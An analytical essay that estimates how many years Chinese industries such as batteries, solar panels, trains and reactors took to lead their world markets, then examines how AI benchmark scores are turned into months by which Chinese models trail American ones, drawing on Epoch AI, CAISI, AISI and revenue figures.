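The drone maker DJI started in Shenzhen in 2006, launched its ready-to-fly Phantom in January 2013, and dominated the consumer market by about 2014. Parrot of France had been selling a camera drone since 2010, but no company was an entrenched leader, and DJI had no licensed design to absorb. The drone industry is therefore closer to a case of firms starting at about the same time than to one of catching up.

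China bought its first large foreign reactors from French suppliers under a 1986 contract, and many of its later reactors are derived from them. By about 2008 China had more reactors under construction than any other country, though Russia has remained the leading exporter. In 2007 China ordered four of Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactors under a contract that also transferred the technology. ITIF thinks this deal greatly sped up the industry's development, and says hackers working with the Chinese military stole more AP1000 designs in 2010.

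In December 2023 a reactor at Shidao Bay became the first fourth-generation plant in commercial service. It holds its fuel in graphite balls, an idea that came from German research, and owes little to the AP1000. The 1986 contract is therefore a safer starting point for the industry as a whole than 2007, which would give a lag of 16 years.

### The dates in one table

| Industry | Start | Largest share | Years | First frontier product | Years |
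|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car batteries | 2011, CATL begins | 2017 | 6 | 2019, pack without separate modules | 8 |
| Solar panels | 2001, Suntech begins | 2008 | 7 | 2022, record cell (provisional) | 21 |
| Ships | 2002, government sets its goal | 2009 | 7 | 2020, first giant container ship to run on liquefied gas | 18 |
| Consumer drones | 2006, DJI begins | about 2014 | 8 | 2013, Phantom | 7 |
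| High-speed trains | 2004, transfer contracts | 2016 at the latest | 12 at most | 2010, CRH380A | 6 |
| Wind turbines | 1998, Goldwind begins | 2010 | 12 | 2023, 16-megawatt turbine | 25 |
| Displays | 2003, BOE buys Korean business | 2021 | 18 | 2017, panels from the largest glass | 14 |
| Nuclear reactors | 1986, French contract | about 2008 | 22 | 2023, Shidao Bay | 37 |
| Telecom equipment | 1987, Huawei begins | 2012 | 25 | 2008, base station for several network generations | 21 |
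| Memory chips | 2016, CXMT and YMTC begin | not yet | 10+ | 2022, flash chip with over 200 layers | 6 |
| Advanced logic chips | 2000, SMIC begins | not yet | 26+ | not yet | 26+ |
| Petrol cars | 1985, Volkswagen venture | not yet | 41+ | not yet | 41+ |
| Airliners | 1985, McDonnell Douglas contract | not yet | 41+ | not yet | 41+ |

The start dates vary in quality. Seven of them are the founding date of a firm, despite the advice in the rail protocol, because those industries had no single contract that began the transfer. The short times for batteries and ships also leave out years of earlier experience. Medicines aren't in the table because they have several frontier products but no agreed start date.

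The dates for frontier products involve more judgement than those for market share. Requiring a train to keep its lead in speed for five years would move the date from 2010 to 2017. The 2020 container ship was the first of its kind in the world, but its gas tanks used a French design.

### Which indicator moves first

Chinese firms usually gained the largest share of sales before they had a frontier product. The gap was 2 years in batteries, 14 in solar panels, 11 in ships, 13 in wind turbines and 15 in reactors, with a median of 13. In these industries an older or simpler design was good enough to sell in volume, especially in China.

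The order reversed in drones, trains, displays and telecom equipment, where the frontier product came one to six years before the largest share. The rail gap is the least certain, since Chinese firms may have led in deliveries well before 2016. Because these are four of the nine industries, taking the largest share isn't reliable evidence that a Chinese firm's products are still behind.

Memory chips are a sharper exception. YMTC, a state-backed Chinese company, was the first to sell flash memory with more than 200 layers, ahead of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to a teardown that ITIF cites. Apple considered buying YMTC's chips for iPhones sold in China. In December 2022 the American government put YMTC on its export blacklist, and the company laid off a tenth of its staff. YMTC reached the frontier six years after its founding, but it hasn't become the world leader in sales.

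A country can also hold a large share for years without a frontier product, as China has in machine tools. China was the largest producer in 2022, with output of $27.1 billion compared with $5.9 billion for the United States, yet it imported over 90% of its high-end computer-controlled tools. ITIF cites a Chinese engineering journal that puts the industry 15 years behind. Chinese tools ran for 600 to 2,000 hours between failures, while foreign ones averaged over 5,000.

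The lead in patents can come before or after the lead in sales. Huawei passed Ericsson in American and European patent filings four or five years before it passed it in revenue. In solar, Binz and colleagues say China came to dominate patenting shortly after its market share rose, and they call the patents low in quality. Leadership in the home market comes before both in most cases where the dates are known, by 14 years for Huawei. Success abroad tends to come late, as in trains and wind turbines. Experts may recognize China's lead even later. South Korea's official survey did not rank China ahead in batteries until 2024, seven years after CATL became the largest maker.

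### Why an average of the successes is too short

The nine industries that reached the largest share took an average of 13 years, with a median of 12. These figures exclude the four industries that haven't reached it, three of which have already spent longer than any of the nine took.

Recent starts make the bias worse because only the fast ones have had time to finish. An industry that began in 2016 can be on a list of successes today only if it took ten years or less. If it needs 25 years, it won't enter the average until 2041.

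Statisticians have a standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each unfinished case counts for as long as observers have followed it, then drops out:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d ÷ n) over every duration up to t at which an industry finished

For each lag in years, d is the number of industries that took the lead after exactly that long, and n is the number still being followed and still behind just before then. S(t) is the estimated share of industries still behind after t years.

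One of the 13 industries reached leadership after six years, leaving 12 of 13, or 92%, still behind. Two more got there after seven years, which lowered the share to 92% × 10 ÷ 12 = 77%. Memory chips leave the count after ten years because their history only runs that far. At 12 years, eight industries remain in the count.

| Years since the start | Industries still behind and followed | Took the lead | Estimated share still behind |
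|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 92% |
| 7 | 12 | 2 | 77% |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 52% |
| 18 | 6 | 1 | 43% |
| 22 | 5 | 1 | 35% |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 26% |

The median is 18 years, the first duration at which half or fewer of the industries remain behind. That is five years longer than the average of the finished cases and six years longer than their median. For frontier products, the same calculation gives a median of 21 years, compared with an average of 16 for the ten industries that have one.

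The estimate is fragile because there are so few cases. Removing petrol cars lowers the median to 12 years. Dating leadership in wind by Goldwind's first place in 2022, instead of by the combined position of all Chinese makers, raises it to 22. A conventional 95% interval starts at eight years and has no upper limit. The direction of the correction is more reliable than its size, because adding unfinished cases can lengthen the estimate but never shorten it.

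Even 18 years is probably too short for Chinese industries in general. The method assumes that an industry that drops out of the count has the same prospects as the others that have lasted as long, but memory chips face export controls that most of the others never did. The bigger problem is that most of the 13 industries are on the list because they became famous. Historians are unlikely to write about an industry where Chinese firms copied a foreign product, sold it for a few years and gave up.

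Such failures may well be common. Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) simulated how industries change leaders under varying conditions, including how disruptive a new technology was and how capable the old leaders were at the start. In some runs catch-up was aborted, and in others the old leader kept its position or won it back. A simulation can't establish how often these outcomes occur in real life, but it shows that failure doesn't require unusual circumstances. A fairer sample would follow every industry on a list drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as the ten sectors in Made in China 2025.

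### Do short technology cycles help?

Keun Lee, the South Korean economist who developed the catch-up cycle with Malerba, expects latecomers to do best where knowledge goes out of date quickly. The leaders' experience is worth less there, and new chances to enter come more often. He measures this with patents:

technology cycle time = the average age of the patents that a new patent cites

A 2010 patent that cites patents from 2008, 2004 and 1997 has a cycle time of (2 + 6 + 13) ÷ 3 = 7 years.

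In *A dynamic multi-sector analysis of technological catch-up*, Rosiello and Maleki (2021) tested the idea on solar power, wind power, and oil and gas extraction, using patents from 1980 to 2016. They measured catch-up by whether patenting was spreading each year from the leading countries to others. They then checked whether catch-up went with shorter cycles, after allowing for features such as how easily firms can protect their inventions. It went with shorter cycles in solar and in oil and gas, and with longer cycles in wind. Wind's cycles shortened markedly after 1990, but its patenting stopped spreading around 1994, and the European leaders kept control of the designs for how a turbine's parts work together.

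Complexity slowed catch-up in all three industries. Rosiello and Maleki measured it by how strongly the technical fields in an industry's patents depend on each other. In a complex industry, a latecomer that masters one component still has to know how it affects the rest. This result is more consistent than the one for cycle time, but there are only 37 yearly observations per industry. The study also covers catch-up by all countries, not just China, and its measure leaves out unpatented knowledge.

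Only two industries in the table have a cycle time from that study, and solar fits the theory while wind doesn't. The others can be sorted only roughly. Drones fit because they use fast-changing electronics and China took the lead quickly. Airliners also fit, since their technology changes slowly and China's progress has been slow. Telecom equipment and logic chips don't fit. Phones, information technology and semiconductors are the usual examples of short cycles, yet Huawei took 25 years to lead and SMIC is still behind after 26. Ships are the opposite exception, because Chinese yards took the lead quickly with decades-old technology.

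A short cycle can also hurt a latecomer by making its new skills obsolete before it has earned anything from them. Japanese memory-chip makers had this trouble in the 1970s. Lee's argument therefore probably holds only for firms that can already learn fast. That makes it harder to test, because we usually judge how fast a firm can learn by whether it catches up.

### Windows of opportunity

Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that latecomers can overtake leaders when a new technology makes everyone start again. They called this a window of opportunity. Lee and Malerba added windows opened by changes in demand, including recessions in which established firms cut investment, and by government policy. A latecomer still has to respond, whether by following the leader's path at lower cost, skipping a stage, or taking its own path while the leader keeps to its existing one.

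Batteries are an example of a separate path. A few years ago most of the industry regarded iron-based cells as obsolete, but CATL and other Chinese firms kept improving them. ITIF puts these cells' share of the electric car market at about 40%.

For three industries it is possible to date both the window and the lead:

| Industry | Window | Largest share | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | about 2001, Germany's guaranteed prices create a mass market | 2008 | 7 |
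| Wind turbines | about 2005, Chinese policy expands home demand | 2010 | 5 |
| Ships | 2006, large subsidies begin | 2009 | 3 |

These gaps are short, which supports the idea that a long catch-up includes years of waiting and learning before a window opens. Goldwind had been making turbines for seven years when domestic demand took off. But there are only three cases, and two are green industries. *Green windows of opportunity* (Lema, Fu and Rabellotti, 2020) argues that windows in these industries differ markedly from those elsewhere because environmental policy does much to open them.

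A larger weakness is that windows are easy to identify in hindsight. All nine finished industries had one of some kind, but so did the unfinished ones. Petrol-car makers had the fastest-growing car market in the world, and the state heavily supported airliners and chips. A window may be necessary, but on this evidence it doesn't distinguish the industries that took the lead from those that didn't. Rosiello and Maleki also found no significant effect of growth in world energy use on catch-up in any of their three industries. That is a weak test of the demand window, because energy use can grow without much new demand for solar panels.

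Firms sometimes create their own window of opportunity. Binz and colleagues describe how Origin Water, a Beijing company, reverse-engineered a foreign system that cleans wastewater with fine membranes. It and its allies then lobbied for discharge standards so strict that almost no other technology could meet them. Chinese firms entered this business in the early 2000s and had the largest share of manufacturing by the early 2010s. In a case like this, the policy is partly a result of the firm's ability, so it can't fully explain the firm's success.

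### Know-how and certification

Some knowledge fits into a manual or a machine, and some is tacit, which means that people mostly learn it by doing the work. Binz and colleagues expected leadership to change hands fastest where knowledge is easy to write down and every customer buys the same product. They compared four industries, drawing on 143 interviews from earlier studies:

| Industry | Main way of learning | Product | Time between changes of leader |
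|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | science | standard | under 10 years |
| Solar water heaters | practice | standard | 15–20 years |
| Membrane water treatment | science | made to order | 15–20 years |
| Wind turbines | practice | made to order | over 25 years |

The results match the prediction, but there is only one industry of each type, and the researchers chose each as a typical example. The times also measure how long one country led before the next took over, not how long China spent learning. Chinese firms needed about ten years in membranes and 12 in wind. Some of the underlying figures look doubtful. Binz and colleagues give Chinese firms over 60% of world solar panel output by 2007, while other counts put China at around a third or less.

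Solar is still the clearest case of easily transferred knowledge, because a newcomer could buy a working production line. Wind fits the explanation better when the lag is measured by frontier products (25 years) than by market share (12 years), because protected home demand let Chinese makers grow while they were still learning. Petrol cars also fit, as Shanghai Volkswagen's experience with the Santana shows.

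Certification also slows entry by making each attempt take longer. ITIF puts the average construction time of a Chinese reactor at about seven years, and a new design needs approval before building starts. An airliner must pass years of tests. Drones, by contrast, faced almost no such hurdle in 2013. Reactors and airliners support this explanation most directly of the cases in the table. High-speed trains count against it, since they also need approval but Chinese firms had a frontier product in six years, perhaps because the ministry that bought the trains also ran the railways and set the rules.

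Export controls cause part of SMIC's lag in logic chips, so know-how and certification can't fully explain it. Logic chips are a poor guide to how long the other industries should take, because no other industry in the table has been cut off for years from the main production tool its rivals use.

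## Turning AI test scores into months behind

The matched-launch method suits AI models better than chips or airliners. Developers release models every few weeks, on exact dates, and anyone can give the same tasks to an American and a Chinese model and score the results. A new model usually goes on sale the day its developer announces it, so analysts seldom have to decide when volume production began. The hard part is deciding what counts as equal performance. Analysts can compare phone chips by transistor density, but a language model writes software, solves equations and finds security holes, and it may be two months behind at one task and eight months behind at another.

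Estimates of how far behind leading Chinese models are in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and subjects, but much of it comes from how test scores are converted into months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, so two models' scores can be compared even if they weren't run on all the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

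Epoch AI calculates the lag by taking the best Chinese score on each day and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Between 2023 and 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months and still growing.

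The average includes the long waits between Chinese releases, so it will be higher than a launch-day figure like those for chips.

The measured lag depends on the rule used. Suppose the best American score is 140 from January and 147 from June, and a Chinese model reaches 145 in November. One rule counts from the last date when the best American score was no higher than 145. That was the end of May, so the lag is five months. Another approach is to draw a straight line between the two American releases, as Comin and colleagues did for computer use. The line reaches 145 in mid-April, so the lag is about 6.4 months.

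| Rule | Chinese model scores 145 | Chinese model scores 146.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the US leader was last no better (one-point tie) | 5 months | 0 |
| Time since a US model first scored as high | 5 months | 5 months |
| Straight line between US releases | 6.4 months | 5.4 months |

At 146.5, the Chinese model is within a point of the current leader, so it has caught up under the first rule but is still five months behind under the second. AI scores rise in steps, so the first and last dates at which the frontier was at a given level can be months apart. If the frontier rose smoothly, the two dates would be the same. The steps show what customers could use, while the straight line is a guess at what the American developer could do, since by April it presumably had a model in its laboratory that scored above 140.

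Small revisions can change real lag estimates just as much. On the scores that Epoch AI published at the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below o3, which put the Chinese lag at seven and a half months on the day of its release, 1 December. By May 2026, Epoch AI had re-estimated the difference at 0.8 points. Under the one-point rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 then ties with o3 and with Grok 4, an American model from July 2025. The first model clearly above it is GPT-5, which reduces the lag to just under four months. Both estimates are uncertain, because the margin of error on DeepSeek-V3.2's score runs from 143 to 152.

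For its 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI replaced the one-point tie with a statistical one. It draws random samples from its benchmark results, refits the index to each, and treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule produced the four-month average for early 2026, which would have been six months if the open-weight model's central estimate had to be higher. The 5% rule favors the follower, and it makes the lag look shorter when data are thin, because a model that has taken fewer tests has a wider margin of error and can more easily tie with a stronger rival.

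### CAISI's method

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, works from individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

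If a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its chance of success p is 50%. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar curve but lets each benchmark have its own slope.) CAISI runs the models, finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, and gives each subject equal weight. It then converts θ to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

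In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) gave it 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The two had come out within a day or so of each other. The deficit of 460 points translates into odds as follows:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

The margins of error are 28 points on each score, so anything from about 11 to 18 is plausible. What odds of 14 to 1 mean in practice depends on the task:

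| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The two models score almost the same on easy tasks but far apart on hard ones, so a gap in percentage points means little until we know how hard the test is.

The 460 points measure the gap in scores. To estimate the lag in time, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro resembled and found GPT-5, which was about eight months older. If that match is right, American developers had multiplied their models' odds of success by 14 in those eight months.

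Giving each model a single number assumes that a model that is better at mathematics is better at everything else by the same factor. V4 Pro doesn't fit that assumption well, because it matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but was far behind on software and security. The overall lag that CAISI reports therefore depends partly on which subjects it included and how it weighted them.

### Tests that the developer chose

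DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. The eight-month figure is for the same model in the same week.

This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. A developer can run thirty benchmarks and report the fifteen on which its model did best, and it may also have tuned the model on the kinds of task found in well-known benchmarks. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. As an American government agency, CAISI might have reasons to find Chinese models behind, but these precautions left it less room to skew its results than DeepSeek had.

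The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it at most two months behind. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was clearly weaker than Opus 4.6, then four months old, on CAISI's own private software test, and that overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

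The estimated Chinese lag fell from eight months to six between April and June, but part of the improvement may come from a change in the tests. The July assessment lists no test of abstract reasoning, which was one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects.

### Public and private benchmarks

The questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise on them, whereas the owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret. One way to compare the two is to set score thresholds on each benchmark, for instance every five percentage points, and record how long open-weight models took to reach each threshold after a closed model did. Across 17 benchmarks, leading open-weight models in spring 2026 were four to six months behind closed models on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

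The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train harder for the public tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible, and warns that its own index, which needs models with plenty of public results, may understate the lag for that reason. CAISI's results for V4 Pro look like support for it at first:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
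| PUMaC 2024 | school mathematics contest | public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate science | public | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and research science | public | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software faults | public | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | partly private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | private | 78% | 44% |
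| CTF-Archive-Diamond | computer security | public | 71% | 32% |

The gaps on the two private tests are 33 and 34 points, compared with seven or less on the first four. But the widest gap, 39 points, is on a public test, where CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks. The private tests are also hard and cover subjects where V4 Pro is weak, which makes it hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject. Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it would show no lag even if GPT-5.5 were far better at mathematics.

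Technical faults can also exaggerate the lag measured on private tests. Test owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and some of these companies run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Even then, the model scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

The lag measured on private tests is probably closer to what a user would notice, because real work doesn't come from a published list of questions. Private tests may still understate the follower's lag, because developers train on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and private benchmarks consist largely of them.

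### Open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones

Several of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but people quote them as the gap between China and the United States. For 2026 this introduces little error. In the May scores of the Epoch AI index, the best Chinese model was the open-weight Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, slightly ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2. In December the best open-weight model was still Chinese.

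The choice between open-weight and Chinese models does matter for earlier years. Until about the middle of 2024, the leading open-weight models were often Meta's, so a comparison limited to Chinese models shows a noticeably longer lag for that period. This helps explain two results that seem to conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives an average lag of around three months for open-weight models in October 2025, while Epoch AI's average for Chinese models over nearly the same years was seven months. The difference in tie rules probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

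The open-weight lag could again become a poor stand-in for the Chinese lag. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. If an American company overtakes the Chinese ones in open-weight models, the open-weight lag will shrink while the Chinese lag stays the same.

The date of an open-weight release also needs care, because some developers offer a model online first and publish the weights later. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). October is the better date for measuring the ability of Chinese developers, while November is the right one for measuring when anyone could download a model of that quality.

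### Models that stay in the laboratory

All these methods compare models that outsiders could test. Developers finish models before they release them, and leading American companies keep some back for safety or commercial reasons. The lag between two developers' actual abilities is:

lag in ability = lag between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

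OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later, on 16 April 2025, though the released version wasn't quite the same model. If a Chinese developer matched o3 with a model it had held back for one month, and released that model eight months after o3's release, the lag in ability would be about 11 months. The delay was only about two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google gave to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October.

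The correction lengthens the Chinese lag only if American developers hold models back for longer than Chinese developers do. That seems likely, since American developers have less need to prove themselves and more reason to worry about misuse. However, nobody outside the companies knows the holding times, and Chinese developers have also started to limit the abilities of the models they release. Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software, so tests of the released model may understate what the company can build.

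American developers put filters around their models to block dangerous requests, so a model can fail a security test that it would have passed without them. CAISI removed this distortion from its capability tests by using versions of the leading American models with the filters switched off. That is the right choice for comparing ability, but it makes the American models look stronger than the versions available to the public.

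### Points that people read as time

Score gaps are easier to find than time lags, and they often appear in headlines as if they showed how far behind someone is. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Because the American models are unnamed, a reader can't look up their release dates to convert the 44-point gap into a lag in months.

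Small gaps mislead in the other direction. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a heading that open models "caught up on capability and price", and notes that the best of them was three points behind the closed leader on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Three points sounds like a tie. But the same publication estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data collected by METR, a research group that measures how long a task an AI model can complete half of the time. (The length is the time a skilled person would need.)

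METR's measure is unusual because it converts neatly into time, as long as progress is steady:

lag = the leader's doubling time × log₂(leader's task length ÷ follower's task length)

In Mozilla's fit, the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months and is 1.74 times that of the open-weight models. The base-2 logarithm of 1.74 is 0.8, so the open-weight models are 0.8 doublings behind, or 4.4 months (0.8 × 5.5).

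A point on Artificial Analysis's main index does not represent a fixed amount of time, partly because the firm keeps changing the tests. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported on 8 December that the best Chinese model on the index, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from a gap of 4 points in January. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version in between, with 60% of the weight on unpublished questions and more long, complex tasks. The American leader had also gained 7 points in little more than a month. At that pace, a gap of 18 points is about three months, no longer than the lag that several analysts had found in the spring.

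The new tests account for only part of the recent widening. According to Huxiu, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one point.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to using any single set of benchmarks across several years, because each benchmark reflects what its designers found difficult at the time. A fixed set avoids the jumps that new versions cause, but over time every leading model passes more of its tests, and a follower can then close the gap without improving at anything that still matters. I expect any long series of AI lags to have one of these problems or the other.

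### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) tried to avoid the problem of changing tests by using a second Artificial Analysis scale, designed for comparisons over time. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, with the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September. The gap is 53 days if counted from Moonshot's announcement of the model in October.

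By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The three-month figure for December 2026 comes from this lag. The two-month figure for November is also correct and describes the same model.

Computer security has had the most independent testing, and the lags there are longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the subject since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on short tasks that test one skill, but was nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI gives the long tests less weight because it has fewer of them, and it thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight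 models. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's security skills to Opus 4.6. The four-month lag is one of the better-supported for any Chinese model because two government testers found it using largely different tasks.

Kimi K3 followed a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the American frontier. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment gives no lag in months. Its overall security score for K3 has a wide margin of error because the score rests on a single benchmark.

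*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, October) uses a security version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), with the frontier at 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The six-to-seven-month lag is as of mid-October. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, so it was at most four to five and a half months behind at launch.

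The newest security result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Mythos 5 came out in June, so K3.1 Pro was four to five months behind when it was released. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed about the same since July.

| Chinese model | Released | Comparable American model | Lag at release | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months | DeepSeek's choice |
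| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI, five subjects |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI, short security tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI, four subjects |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI and AISI, security |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months | AISI, long simulated attacks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | first closed model to score as high | 3 months | Raschka, overall |
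| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights in November | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months | Raschka, overall |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights in November | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months | AISI, long simulated attacks |

Other skills have had less attention. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

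Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the series. It is shrinking in Raschka's, and it was shrinking in AISI's until July. Epoch AI's open-weight average rose slightly, from three months to four, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks shows the lag growing since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. The lag looked short at that point because R1 followed only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering.

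Extrapolating the lag has already failed once. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through the open-weight lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin didn't believe the projection himself. When he did the same for 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months.

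As with chips, equal scores don't mean equal costs. A Chinese model can be cheaper than the older American model it matches and still cost more than the newest ones. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per security task at list prices and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, counting only tasks that both always solved. By December, an American model was cheaper in at least one comparison. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher.

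### Has a Chinese model set the frontier?

No Chinese model had set the overall frontier by early December 2026. Every model that held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to 2025 was American. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Fable 5.2 also led both Artificial Analysis scales in December, and the top ten models on the main scale were all American.

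The CAISI and AISI tests and the developers' own claims agree that at least the Chinese models above were not in the lead. DeepSeek and Z.ai compared their models with American ones that were already on sale, and neither comparison put the Chinese model ahead of everything available. Chinese general-purpose AI has therefore not yet reached the finish line used above for trains and batteries, a first frontier product, and counts as a censored case.

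A Chinese model could reach that line even if none of these lags predicted it. The frontier moves in steps, so a follower that is two months behind on its launch day needs only one early release of its own, or one late American release, to hold the top score for a few weeks. A lead that short would not count under the five-year rule used for the other industries.

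## Whether the other indicators work for AI

Test scores and release dates show how many months Chinese AI models are behind, but not who pays for the models, whose chips they run on or where their methods came from. The indicators used for older industries could help answer those questions, but only where an AI equivalent exists and somebody publishes the numbers.

### Revenue

Revenue is the natural equivalent of market share by value. Z.ai is one of the few Chinese developers with public accounts, because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, after doubling every year since 2022. In the first half of 2026 it took in 954 million yuan, or $142 million, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports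 that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the same six months, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

Anthropic's revenue was therefore about 115 times Z.ai's. It had grown 14-fold in a year while Z.ai's grew fivefold, so the revenue gap widened even though Z.ai's models were only months behind.

A third figure makes Z.ai look much bigger. In August its managers announced annualised revenue of $1.6 billion, up from $1 billion in early July. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) explains that they multiplied one month's revenue by 12. Actual sales in August were about $130 million, nearly as much as in the whole first half. The growth is real, but the $1.6 billion is a projection and shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's six-month total, which is actual revenue.

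The August figure allows a rough estimate of the lag. Anthropic averaged $193 million a month in the first half of 2025. If its sales rose steadily, they passed $130 million a month by about March 2025, which puts Z.ai about 17 months behind in revenue. In CAISI's tests, the model Z.ai released in June was six months behind.

These are two companies, not countries. Large Chinese firms such as Alibaba sell AI models together with cloud computing, so their model revenue is hard to separate, and nobody can yet reliably calculate China's share of the world total.

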